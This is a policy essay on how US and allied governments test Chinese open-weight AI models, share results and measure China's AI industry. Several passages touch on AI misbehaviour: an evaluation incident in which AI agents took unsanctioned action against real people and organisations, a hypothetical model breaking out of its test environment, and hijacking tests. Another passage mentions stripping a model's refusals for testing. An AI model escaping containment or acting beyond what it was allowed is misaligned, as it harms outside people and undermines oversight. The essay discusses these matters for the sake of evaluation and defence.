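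Network attacks raise a similar problem. Kimi K3 broke into an invented company network once in ten attempts. To find out whether it could break into the Treasury's network, testers would need a copy of that network, including its unfixed flaws. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, told officials to plan an "AI test range" for national security within 90 days, if Congress provides the money. It does not mention testing adversaries' models there.

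### How a classified test works

Open weights make secret testing easier. The government needs the developer's help to test a closed American model on classified computers, but it can copy the open-weight GLM-5.2 to an isolated machine on its own.

On an isolated machine, specialists with security clearances can remove the model's refusals and ask it questions whose answers are secret. The isolation also limits the damage if the model contains a backdoor, because the model cannot send data out. The laboratories should still keep the model off the networks that hold their weapons data.

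In the most informative test, a laboratory would give two groups of engineers the same weapons problem, let only one group use the model, and have experienced designers grade the results. In the 1960s the laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information, and within about three years they had a credible design. A modern version of that experiment could measure how much of that time a model saves.

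### The TRAINS Taskforce

The main forum for joint testing is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, CAISI's predecessor chaired the taskforce when it began in November 2024. The first members were the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

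The members write new tests, assess risks together and attack models to find their weaknesses. NIST lists the subjects they cover but doesn't say which agency handles each one. The members' expertise suggests how the work might be divided. The laboratories know nuclear weapons, the health institutes know biology, the NSA and CISA know how attackers get into networks, and the Defense Department knows conventional warfare. CAISI brings the members together and knows the most about testing AI models.

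Outsiders can't judge how well this works. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted in May 2026 that TRAINS had not disclosed its benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the taskforce as a way for other agencies to give feedback on tests of American developers' models, and doesn't mention Chinese models.

The taskforce also has less presidential backing than it did in 2024. It grew out of President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, which NSPM-11 replaced. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from careful governance to fast adoption. Agencies can keep cooperating without a memorandum, but NSPM-11 mentions neither TRAINS nor the Commerce Department.

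The NSA has a separate role in the classified cyber benchmarks that Trump ordered in June 2026. That August, the agency said it wanted access to every model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). It already has access to Chinese open-weight models.

### What the laboratories have disclosed so far

The best-documented laboratory evaluation involves an American model. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

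Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a filter that resulted from this work, but not how much Claude knew about weapons. After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic used the list to build the filter, then tested the filter on hundreds of artificial prompts, and NNSA checked the results.

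The filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. By August 2025 Anthropic was using it on a limited share of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

These figures should be read with some caution. Anthropic reports an overall accuracy of 96.2%, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Harmful conversations are rare in real use, so false alarms matter much more there. If the test included 100 harmless prompts and the filter flagged none, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. In practice, the filter wrongly flagged some conversations about Middle East news, which a second check then cleared.

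The laboratories also do less secret work. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes Mjölnir, a platform that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built with the Energy Department. Utilities and grid operators can upload a model and measure how easily attackers could manipulate it or extract data from it. A utility choosing between Qwen and an American model could use such results without a security clearance.

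### A programme for Chinese models

Remler wants the Energy Department to routinely test Chinese models at the national laboratories. The Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would supply threat scenarios, and the Commerce Department would share CAISI's results as a starting point. The tests would cover military planning, autonomous hacking and biological weapons design. The laboratories would also write summaries and risk ratings that the government could declassify for CAISI to use in its public reports.

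The programme would run on computers from the Genesis Mission, Trump's project to speed up science with AI. Remler argues that this would keep commercial cloud providers from logging sensitive questions, and that the laboratories would need no new infrastructure.

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the White House order behind Genesis, directs the Energy Secretary to build a platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, and to use it on at least 20 problems in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The target date for a first working version was 21 August 2026, 270 days after the order. The order doesn't mention foreign models or testing anyone's model for dangerous abilities.

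It doesn't forbid such tests either, and it requires the platform to follow the rules on classified information. NSPM-11 comes a little closer, because it directs the Energy Secretary to use Genesis to apply AI to national security missions, but that is different from testing an adversary's AI.

The laboratories could probably begin testing on a small scale under the Energy Department's existing nuclear security role. A regular programme should have a written order and its own budget, since scientists working on fusion will want the same chips. Remler is also too optimistic about infrastructure, because a computer set up for open science can't be used for questions about weapons design until someone moves it to a secure network.

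### What Chinese military purchasing reveals

Public documents can answer some questions about military use. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests for proposals, which describe what it wants to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examined thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, The Decoder's summary of the study's wider findings, reports that the PLA has been testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and finding targets, and has also experimented with deepfake tools.

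Contract awards show who the suppliers are. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organisations in the same two years. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties were still the leading winners. But 78% of all winners got only one contract, so a watch list of big defence companies would miss most of the suppliers.

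CSET researchers report in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that the documents also show the PLA asking suppliers to deploy commercial language models from some of China's top AI companies. The researchers found signs that the PLA wants advanced American-designed chips, which is useful evidence for officials who enforce export controls.

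A procurement request shows what an officer wanted, but not whether the product arrived or worked. The PLA presumably keeps its most sensitive purchases secret, and it may publish less about the others as foreign researchers draw attention to them. The two main datasets also end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1.

Even so, the documents could make classified tests much more realistic. Suppose a PLA unit asks for a ship-tracking tool built on Qwen. American testers can download Qwen, train it for the same job and test it on the US Navy's classified data. Planners would learn far more from the result than from Qwen's math score.

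### What intelligence agencies can add

Intelligence agencies can look for information about a company's unreleased models, chips, and training plans, and about any changes Chinese officials have requested to a model. Even learning a release date in advance would be useful, because CAISI could start preparing.

NSPM-11 orders the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. This covers chips, models, their uses, and foreign governments' policies. The State Department must plan how to share the findings with allies.

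The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the NSA, CIA and FBI target Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, lead researchers, chip companies and the laboratories' computer systems. A joint team would work in one place under common leadership. Analysts of Chinese technology at several agencies would see all the raw reports, and outside AI specialists would help interpret them. IFP also wants the agencies to develop ways of monitoring another country's AI computing without its cooperation.

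A joint team makes sense, because a China specialist who has never trained a model may not understand an intercepted message about a training run. Wide access to raw reports is riskier, because a single leak could expose a source inside a Chinese laboratory, who might be killed. The agencies could start by giving a small group full access and widen it only if analysts outside the group are clearly missing things.

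Spying on private companies also needs a limit. President Biden's Executive Order 14086 of 2022 allowed agencies to collect foreign trade secrets to protect national security, but not to give American companies a commercial advantage. Under that rule, agencies could warn CAISI about a dangerous model but could not pass Moonshot's training methods to OpenAI.

Intelligence can also be wrong. An executive may exaggerate what his next model can do to impress investors or a minister. Open-weight releases give the agencies an unusual chance to check their sources. CAISI can test the released model and compare the results with what each source predicted, which shows the agencies which sources to trust in the future.

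### The cost of secrecy

Classified findings reach few of the people who need them. A hospital's security staff usually have no clearances, and a cloud provider can't fix a weakness it isn't allowed to know about. Allied governments may be able to see the evidence, but they can't show it to their own voters or companies.

The administration briefly moved towards more secrecy in June 2026. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order. Analysts expected the government to share less with the public if security agencies took more control. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment in mid-July, so the halt lasted about six weeks at most. But the executive order does not require a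 public report on the classified benchmarks, and agencies are to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Some test results should stay secret. A beginner who asks a model how to build a weapon can't tell whether the answer is right. If a national laboratory announced that GLM-5.2 answers correctly, he would know which model to download and that he could rely on its answer. This reason for secrecy is weaker for hacking, because an attacker can test an exploit himself.

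### How to publish a usable summary

The laboratories could release several things without giving away their tests:

| What to publish | Who could use it | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| A rating on a fixed scale | Buyers and allies | The questions and answers |
| Warning signs of misuse | Companies that host the model | Why experts consider each sign important |
| Defensive instructions | Network operators | How the model got in |
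| Scores on a similar public test | Researchers | The classified test |

The laboratories should define the rating levels before testing so that people know what each one means. One level might mean that the model gives no more help than a search engine, and the next that it helps a trained chemist but not a beginner. The laboratories should rate every model on an agreed list that includes American models.

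NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs of nuclear misuse, which Anthropic used to build a filter. This is a good precedent for sharing warning signs with companies, and an American company that hosts Kimi K3 could put a similar filter in front of the model.

The laboratories could check whether DualChem, a public test, can substitute for their own secret chemistry questions by running ten models on both. If the two tests ranked the models in roughly the same order, outsiders could use a model's DualChem score as a rough guide to its score on the secret test.

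Readers would still have to take the ratings on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith", and the same objection applies to secret ratings of AI models. Reviewers with clearances from outside the programme should therefore check a sample of the ratings against the full results. Staff of the congressional intelligence committees could do this, with technical help from a laboratory that took no part in the tests.

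## How can allied governments share the work?

Allied governments can divide the tests of a new Chinese model and publish the results together. The United States and the United Kingdom did this with Kimi K3 in July 2026, a week after its release. Most other cooperation has been about how to test models, and has produced little public information about any particular Chinese model.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

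The joint assessment consisted of two hacking tests, ExploitBench and a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones". UK AISI and CAISI did not say who ran which, but UK AISI probably ran "The Last Ones" and CAISI probably ran ExploitBench. "The Last Ones" belongs to UK AISI, which had run it on GLM-5.2 earlier that month. CAISI had used ExploitBench in its own report on GLM-5.2, and NIST credits the ExploitBench charts in the joint assessment to CAISI.

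The narrow scope helps explain the speed, and both tests were ready before K3 came out. UK AISI and CAISI also had earlier results to compare K3 with, including results from four closed models that had completed the simulated attack.

The two institutes had worked together before. UK AISI dates their partnership to April 2024, when they agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and make it easier for experts to move between the institutes. Late that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

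Computing costs were probably minor. UK AISI estimates that one attempt at "The Last Ones" with GLM-5.2 costs $46 at advertised prices, so ten attempts cost about $460. A partner like this mainly provides CAISI with skilled staff and a simulated network that it doesn't have to build.

UK AISI planned to run its usual, larger set of cyber tests on K3 once Moonshot released the weights. Its list of posts up to 26 October shows no such follow-up, but does include a report of an accident during a routine cyber evaluation, in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute has since tightened the security of its tests. Governments that share dangerous tests should therefore agree on how to isolate the models, because an accident in one country could damage the joint programme.

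### The International Network shares methods

The widest forum for this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. (Remler counted eleven in June 2026 and ten in August.)

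The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run three joint exercises. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. The network says the teams met weekly to compare details such as how much randomness they allowed in the answers. The aim was to find out how such choices affect scores, and Llama was just a convenient model to use.

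The Network's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the third, which tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. Singapore, Japan and the UK led both exercises. The published participant lists include every Network member except the United States.

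Common methods matter because small choices in testing can change a result substantially. Suppose a hidden instruction hijacks an agent 5% of the time. An institute that tries once per task will report a rate of about 5%. Another institute that tries 25 times per task, and counts the task as a hijacking if any attempt succeeds, will report about 72% ($1 - 0.95^{25} \approx 0.72$), provided the attempts are independent. A reader of both reports might think the institutes tested different models.

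In July 2026 the Network completed its first guidance document, meant for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get a model to perform at its best and keep records. It builds on NIST's guidance, so CAISI should find it easy to follow.

Individual members also published advice on specific problems. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should explain their purpose and methods as openly as possible but withhold dangerous chemical, biological and cyber questions and the details of jailbreaks. France's institute recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform, then starting with light tests and running deeper ones only if the light tests find something. For example, a French official deciding whether a ministry may use Qwen for email would start with a quick hijacking test rather than a mathematics test, because a good mathematics score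 wouldn't change the decision.

A bank in Seoul still cannot learn from this work whether the model it has just downloaded is easy to hijack. To inform the bank, governments have to publish findings on a named model, and the company that made it can object, complain to its own government or threaten trade consequences. The Network has so far kept to the easier task of agreeing on how to measure models. That was a necessary first step, because a joint finding is of little use if the partners measured different things.

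### Proposals for a smaller group

Remler thinks the Network can't do more than this. He says that some members hedge between Washington and Beijing, that the Network doesn't operate at the level where governments make policy, and that it has no mandate to share intelligence or coordinate restrictions.

In June 2026 he proposed a group led by the State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy. It would start with the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Israel, the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan. Officials at the level of assistant secretary or above would meet every month, so that the people in the room could make decisions or directly inform them. Within four months they would set up:

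- a common procedure for evaluating Chinese AI systems
- a schedule for releasing test results and threat warnings in a coordinated order
- a standing process for joint action against Chinese developers and systems.

Remler admits that the group could become another series of meetings that achieves little. He would dissolve it if it had no measurable results after a year. That is an unusually good rule for a diplomatic body, but its weakness is that the group's own members would presumably decide what counts as a result.

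Two months later, in Just Security, he suggested a more modest step, in which close partners would regularly run assessments like the Kimi K3 test. Testing bodies from governments outside the Network, such as India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan, could also take part.

The August proposal is the better place to start. It needs fewer senior officials, and two of the partners have already shown that it works. It also keeps testing apart from punishment. If the same committee measured Kimi K4 and planned joint action against Moonshot, Beijing could easily claim that the committee had chosen the tests to justify the action. The political group could still meet, but it should receive the test results only after the technical institutes have settled them.

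Regular joint assessments would also ease CAISI's workload. Testing 28 major Chinese releases a year would keep almost two full teams busy at CAISI, but if four institutes shared the work equally, each would need only about 154 days. Coordination would take up some of the time saved, and CAISI would still have to check the results it most depends on.

The partners could also divide the work by subject. UK AISI has the cyber ranges, CAISI has the hijacking tests, and Taiwanese testers know Beijing's political vocabulary better than CAISI's staff do. Estonia's intelligence service has already shown that DeepSeek distorts subjects that CAISI's questions about China don't cover.

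### What other governments do alone

Several governments have examined Chinese AI products by themselves, mostly under privacy or intelligence law:

| Government | Legal basis | What it did and found |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | National Intelligence Services Act | In November 2025 the National Security Bureau reported on five Chinese AI apps. They broke between 8 and 11 of 15 security rules, and some of their answers repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan. |
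| South Korea | Personal Information Protection Act | In April 2025 the privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent data abroad without consent, including users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate. Downloads, which DeepSeek had suspended, resumed after it made changes. |
| Japan | Act on the Protection of Personal Information | In February 2025 the privacy regulator warned users that DeepSeek stores their data in China, where Chinese law applies. |
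| Italy | EU General Data Protection Regulation | In January 2025 the privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek said that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it. |

Most of these findings concern apps and the companies' servers. Taiwan's inspection comes closest to CAISI's work because it also examined what the models wrote, including code for attacking networks. But it tested finished apps, so its results aren't directly comparable with those from CAISI's tests of downloaded weights.

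South Korea's regulator got the Chinese developer DeepSeek to change its behaviour, which CAISI has no power to do. The regulator had leverage because it could let DeepSeek back into Korean app stores, but that kind of leverage doesn't work on weights that people have already downloaded.

### The European Commission's new power

The European Commission has the strongest legal power. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. These rules apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, including Chinese companies.

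Article 92 of the act lets the Commission evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or when a company's documents aren't enough to determine whether the company follows the rules. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

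This could fill the biggest gap in American testing, which is models whose weights nobody can download. If Moonshot kept its next model closed but offered it in Europe, the Commission could demand documents and better access.

Italy's experience with DeepSeek suggests that a Chinese company with no office or assets in Europe might ignore a fine for a long time, or leave the European market if the demands become too intrusive. The power is therefore most useful against companies that want to do business in Europe, such as Alibaba, which sells cloud services there.

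The US government might not see the results either. The act requires the Commission to protect confidential business information and allows it to share that information only with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. CAISI is not a regulator, so it might not qualify. The Commission could avoid this problem by publishing a summary that leaves out trade secrets.

Remler's core group includes Germany and the Netherlands but neither France nor the European Commission. This keeps the group small, but it leaves out the Commission, the only partner that can legally compel a Chinese developer to cooperate. The Commission should at least take part in the technical work.

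### Why cooperation is hard

The allies don't all see China the same way. Germany sells cars and machinery there, South Korea sells memory chips, and some governments would rather have cheap Chinese models than depend entirely on American ones. China is also offering the allies an alternative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. President Xi Jinping has promised to work through it with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Kenya and Singapore, both members of the Network, are in those regions.

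Britain has its own reasons to keep some distance from Washington. In April 2026 its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). UK AISI signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May, and the British and German governments issued a joint statement in June. These links would help allies test Chinese models without CAISI if the US lost interest.

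The United States is also an awkward partner for Europe. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so American officials may be reluctant to help the Commission enforce rules that also apply to OpenAI and Google. The two sides could still agree on a hijacking test for GLM-5.3 without agreeing on what the law should require of American companies.

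Allies may also wonder whether Washington would stand by a joint finding that upset Beijing. The US and China have extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A Dutch minister who publicly criticised a Chinese company would look foolish if the White House dropped the subject a week later. Agreeing on a fixed publication date before the tests begin would reduce this risk.

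Secrecy limits what allied governments can exchange. Britain, Canada and Australia share a great deal of intelligence with the United States, while India and Poland have narrower arrangements. Joint assessments should therefore rely on unclassified tests, and the governments that can exchange secrets could do so separately.

### Do joint findings look less partisan?

Remler expects joint assessments to make restrictions "much harder for Beijing to dismiss as American protectionism". He is probably right about the effect on allied governments and companies, which matters more than the effect on Beijing. A German manufacturer that distrusts the US Commerce Department may take seriously a report that its own government helped write.

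How much public credibility a partner adds depends on which country it is. UK AISI and CAISI are so close that a sceptic may count them as one source. A similar finding from Singapore or India, which try to stay on good terms with both the US and China, would persuade more people. Remler's preference for strategically aligned countries makes sense for sharing intelligence, but countries that hedge are the most valuable partners for public credibility.

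Separate tests are also better evidence than a shared one. Suppose two institutes each have a one in ten chance of setting up a model badly. If they work independently, both will make a mistake about one time in a hundred. If they share a setup, both will be wrong one time in ten, and the second institute's agreement will make readers more confident without giving them more evidence. The partners should run at least one test twice, in different places, and publish both scores even when they differ.

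### What authority does the US need?

The president can make a non-binding arrangement with allies under his constitutional power over foreign relations, without a new law or a vote in Congress. The 2024 agreement between the American and British institutes was one such arrangement. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 also lists cooperation with strategic allies on assessing AI systems among the government's activities, which gives NIST a firm basis for joint tests.

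Since 2023, the Case-Zablocki Act has required the State Department to send Congress the text of non-binding arrangements that could significantly affect foreign policy. A plan to run the same benchmark in two countries probably wouldn't qualify, but a standing process for joint action against Chinese companies probably would.

A non-binding arrangement can't override the laws on sharing information. Officials still need authority to share classified information, and they can give nuclear weapons data only to governments with a special agreement, which Britain has had since 1958. The Trade Secrets Act generally forbids officials to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority, so CAISI would normally need OpenAI's permission to give Japan the test results for an unreleased OpenAI model. But it can freely share its tests of a Chinese model it has downloaded.

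Taiwan needs a special arrangement because the United States has no formal diplomatic relations with it. American officials deal with Taiwan through the American Institute in Taiwan, a private non-profit. Germany, Japan and the other proposed members don't recognise Taiwan either, and a monthly meeting of senior officials would be a larger diplomatic step for them than a meeting of engineers.

### The talks with Beijing

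The US government has also started discussing AI risks with China, whose models it is testing. The two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes the announcement. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the same two agreements but refers to artificial intelligence rather than super intelligence. Both governments expected the next round in November.

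Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would mean sharing methods, as the Network does, but he did not promise to exchange results.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue that month.

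The incident channel was still mostly an idea in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says the US and China each first need a domestic system that requires big AI companies to report serious incidents, and must then agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on to each other. He thinks an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger for such a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

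The United States does not generally require its AI companies to report accidents to the government, though the Super Intelligence Force is considering a reporting requirement for security breaches. Without a general requirement, the White House might have to learn of an accident from the press, as the Chinese government would.

### Should the US exchange test results with China?

Exchanging findings with Chinese testers could prevent some accidents. CAISI might discover that a Chinese model tends to break out of its test environment and attack outside computers. That model would endanger Chinese hospitals as much as American ones, and its developer would be best placed to fix the next version. Chinese testers might in turn have seen warning signs in models that CAISI can't yet download.

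Talks could also correct each side's assumptions. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal is for the two governments to discuss how they see the risks and what each can do at home to reduce them. Such discussions take little effort and reveal no secrets.

The main argument against sharing detailed results is that they reveal the tests, which a Chinese developer could then train its next model to pass. A list of the hacking tasks a model completed would also help China's security services choose a model for hacking. Sharing detailed results about American models would carry the same risks, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have good reason to object if CAISI did so.

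The US would also struggle to verify what it received. Beijing could report only its successes, or describe a dangerous model as harmless. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" on 20 November and said people were using them in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved close to the most that the relationship can currently support.

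The two governments could start with a small experiment that requires little trust. An institute in each country would run the same public tests on GLM-5.2 and one American open-weight model, then publish the scores and settings. Both models are available to anyone, so neither side would reveal anything secret. If the scores matched, Chinese complaints about biased American testing would be somewhat less convincing. If they differed, the engineers could look for the reason.

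If a specific failure in a model endangers people outside the country that built it, the US should tell its allies and then China. It should keep the test questions, attack methods and classified results to itself. South Korea and Taiwan would be much less willing to share their own findings if they suspected the US might pass them to China.

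## What should a regular report on a foreign AI industry measure?

A regular report on China's AI industry should measure how much computing power Chinese developers have, what their models cost to use, and who uses them. Tests of individual models don't measure these things. The most quoted figures come from one website, OpenRouter, which may handle only 1–2% of the world's AI traffic.

### The proposal for a six-monthly report

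Writing for CNAS, Remler recommends that the Commerce Department publish a report every six months on China's AI industry and its supply chains. Officials would use it to set export controls, screen investments and decide on other restrictions. He also wants it to inform Congress because, he says, nearly all US action against China's AI industry since 2017 has come from the executive branch, and lawmakers have no baseline for judging whether it works.

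The report would add context to CAISI's tests. A test can show that GLM-5.2 is good at hacking, but not how many chips Z.ai has for training its next model or how many American companies have built GLM-5.2 into their products. If Chinese models kept improving while the supply of chips shrank, officials would need to know why before tightening chip controls again.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Power Report Act* (2025) would require a first report of this kind within 180 days of becoming law, then one a year for three years. In June 2026 its sponsor, James Moylan of Guam, offered the same text as an amendment, apparently to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) states that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed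 a defence bill by mid-October. It is unclear whether either bill includes the report.

The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), from Senators Husted and Warner, is the most detailed version. It lists 16 subjects, from the transistor counts of Huawei's chips to the price of humanoid robots. That is too much to cover every six months, and some of it is impossible to measure. For each important model, the list includes the total number of tokens processed worldwide, but nobody can count the tokens that downloaded copies process on private machines. The Commerce Department could instead publish a few fast-changing figures every six months and a full report once a year.

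The Senate bill has two other weaknesses. It requires an unclassified report to Congress but doesn't require anyone to publish it. It also asks the Commerce and State Departments to judge how well US export controls work, although Commerce runs most of those controls. An outside auditor, such as the Government Accountability Office, should check that assessment.

### Downloads and derivative models

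CAISI has already started counting downloads. In its first evaluation, it found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000%, to about 11 times their starting level, between January and September 2025, according to NIST. That starting level was low because DeepSeek released R1 only in late January.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. A test server that fetches a model every night adds 365 downloads a year but no users, while a bank that downloads the model once and offers it to 20,000 employees adds only one download. NIST's summary also doesn't specify whether the figure compares monthly downloads or running totals. A running total can never fall, even if everyone stops using the model.

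BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads by January 2026 and that developers had built more than 200,000 other models on them. It also attributes 17.1% of downloads to Chinese developers' models and 15.8% to American developers' models. The remaining two-thirds belong to everyone else, probably including many people who re-upload other developers' models.

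Derivative models are slightly better evidence of use, since someone had to do some work to make them. But many are abandoned experiments or compressed copies, and the count misses any model whose maker doesn't say what it was built on. Commerce could ask Hugging Face how many separate organisations download each model, excluding automated requests. That number would still miss copies shared within a company.

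### Prices

Chinese models usually look 60% to 90% cheaper than American ones. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, gives a price of $0.14 per million input tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $5.00 for GPT-5.5, which is 36 times as much, but this overstates the usual gap because it compares a small, fast model with a flagship. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Its chief executive says the switch saves millions.

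CAISI found the opposite in 2025. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 to reach a similar level of performance on 13 benchmarks. Both findings can be true, because a model with cheap tokens may use more of them or fail more often:

$$\text{cost per solved task} = \frac{\text{price per token} \times \text{tokens per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}$$

For example, a model priced at $1 per million tokens that uses 300,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $0.60 per solved task. A model priced at $4 per million tokens that uses 60,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $0.30.

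NIST overstated this result in its headline, "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", because the finding is based on only one American model. Cost per solved task is still the right measure, and CAISI could update it for every major model at little extra expense because it already runs the tasks.

Current prices for Chinese models may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. A company that chooses Moonshot's Kimi for its low price should know whether Moonshot can sustain that price.

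### Share of API traffic

OpenRouter passes users' requests on to many different models and publishes weekly totals, which makes it the easiest place to watch models compete. The Chinese share has grown very quickly:

| Period | Chinese share of OpenRouter tokens |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% |
| Average for the year before February 2026 | 11% |
| February to early July 2026 | At least 30% every week, with a peak of 46% |
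| August 2026 | More than 60% |

The first three rows come from CNBC's reporting and the last from Fortune (2026), and the two sources may not measure the same thing. Park describes CNBC's figures as business use, but The Decoder describes them as the platform's traffic. Fortune's figure covers all traffic. Some of the jump between July and August could therefore come from a change in who was counted.

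The bigger problem is that OpenRouter is not a typical sample. TBPN Digest (2026) puts OpenRouter's share of global tokens at 1–2% and notes that customers of OpenAI or Anthropic usually go to those companies directly. If OpenRouter handles 2% of the world's tokens and Chinese models process 60% of those, the Chinese models' traffic on OpenRouter is only 1.2% of the world total, and analysts can learn almost nothing from OpenRouter's figures about the other 98% of tokens.

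Token counts also exaggerate cheap models' share of spending. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) notes that some premium developers charge 10 to 30 times as much per token. If Chinese models had 60% of the tokens and every American token cost 10 times as much, the Chinese share of spending would be about 13%. At 30 times, it would be about 5%.

Free offers also distort the figures. Dataconomy reports that they inflated the token count for MiniMax M2.5 in early 2026. It also reports that programming grew from 11% to over half of OpenRouter's tokens during 2025. A rising share may therefore partly reflect coding agents, which use far more tokens than a person asking questions.

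OpenRouter is still useful for spotting changes early. The Commerce Department should publish OpenRouter's figures alongside totals from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and show tokens, spending and customer numbers separately.

### Use by American companies

By mid-July 2026, Chinese models were processing a record 58% of American firms' tokens on OpenRouter, according to Fortune. This is a share of tokens, not of firms, so a few heavy users could account for most of it. It also leaves out companies that run models on their own machines.

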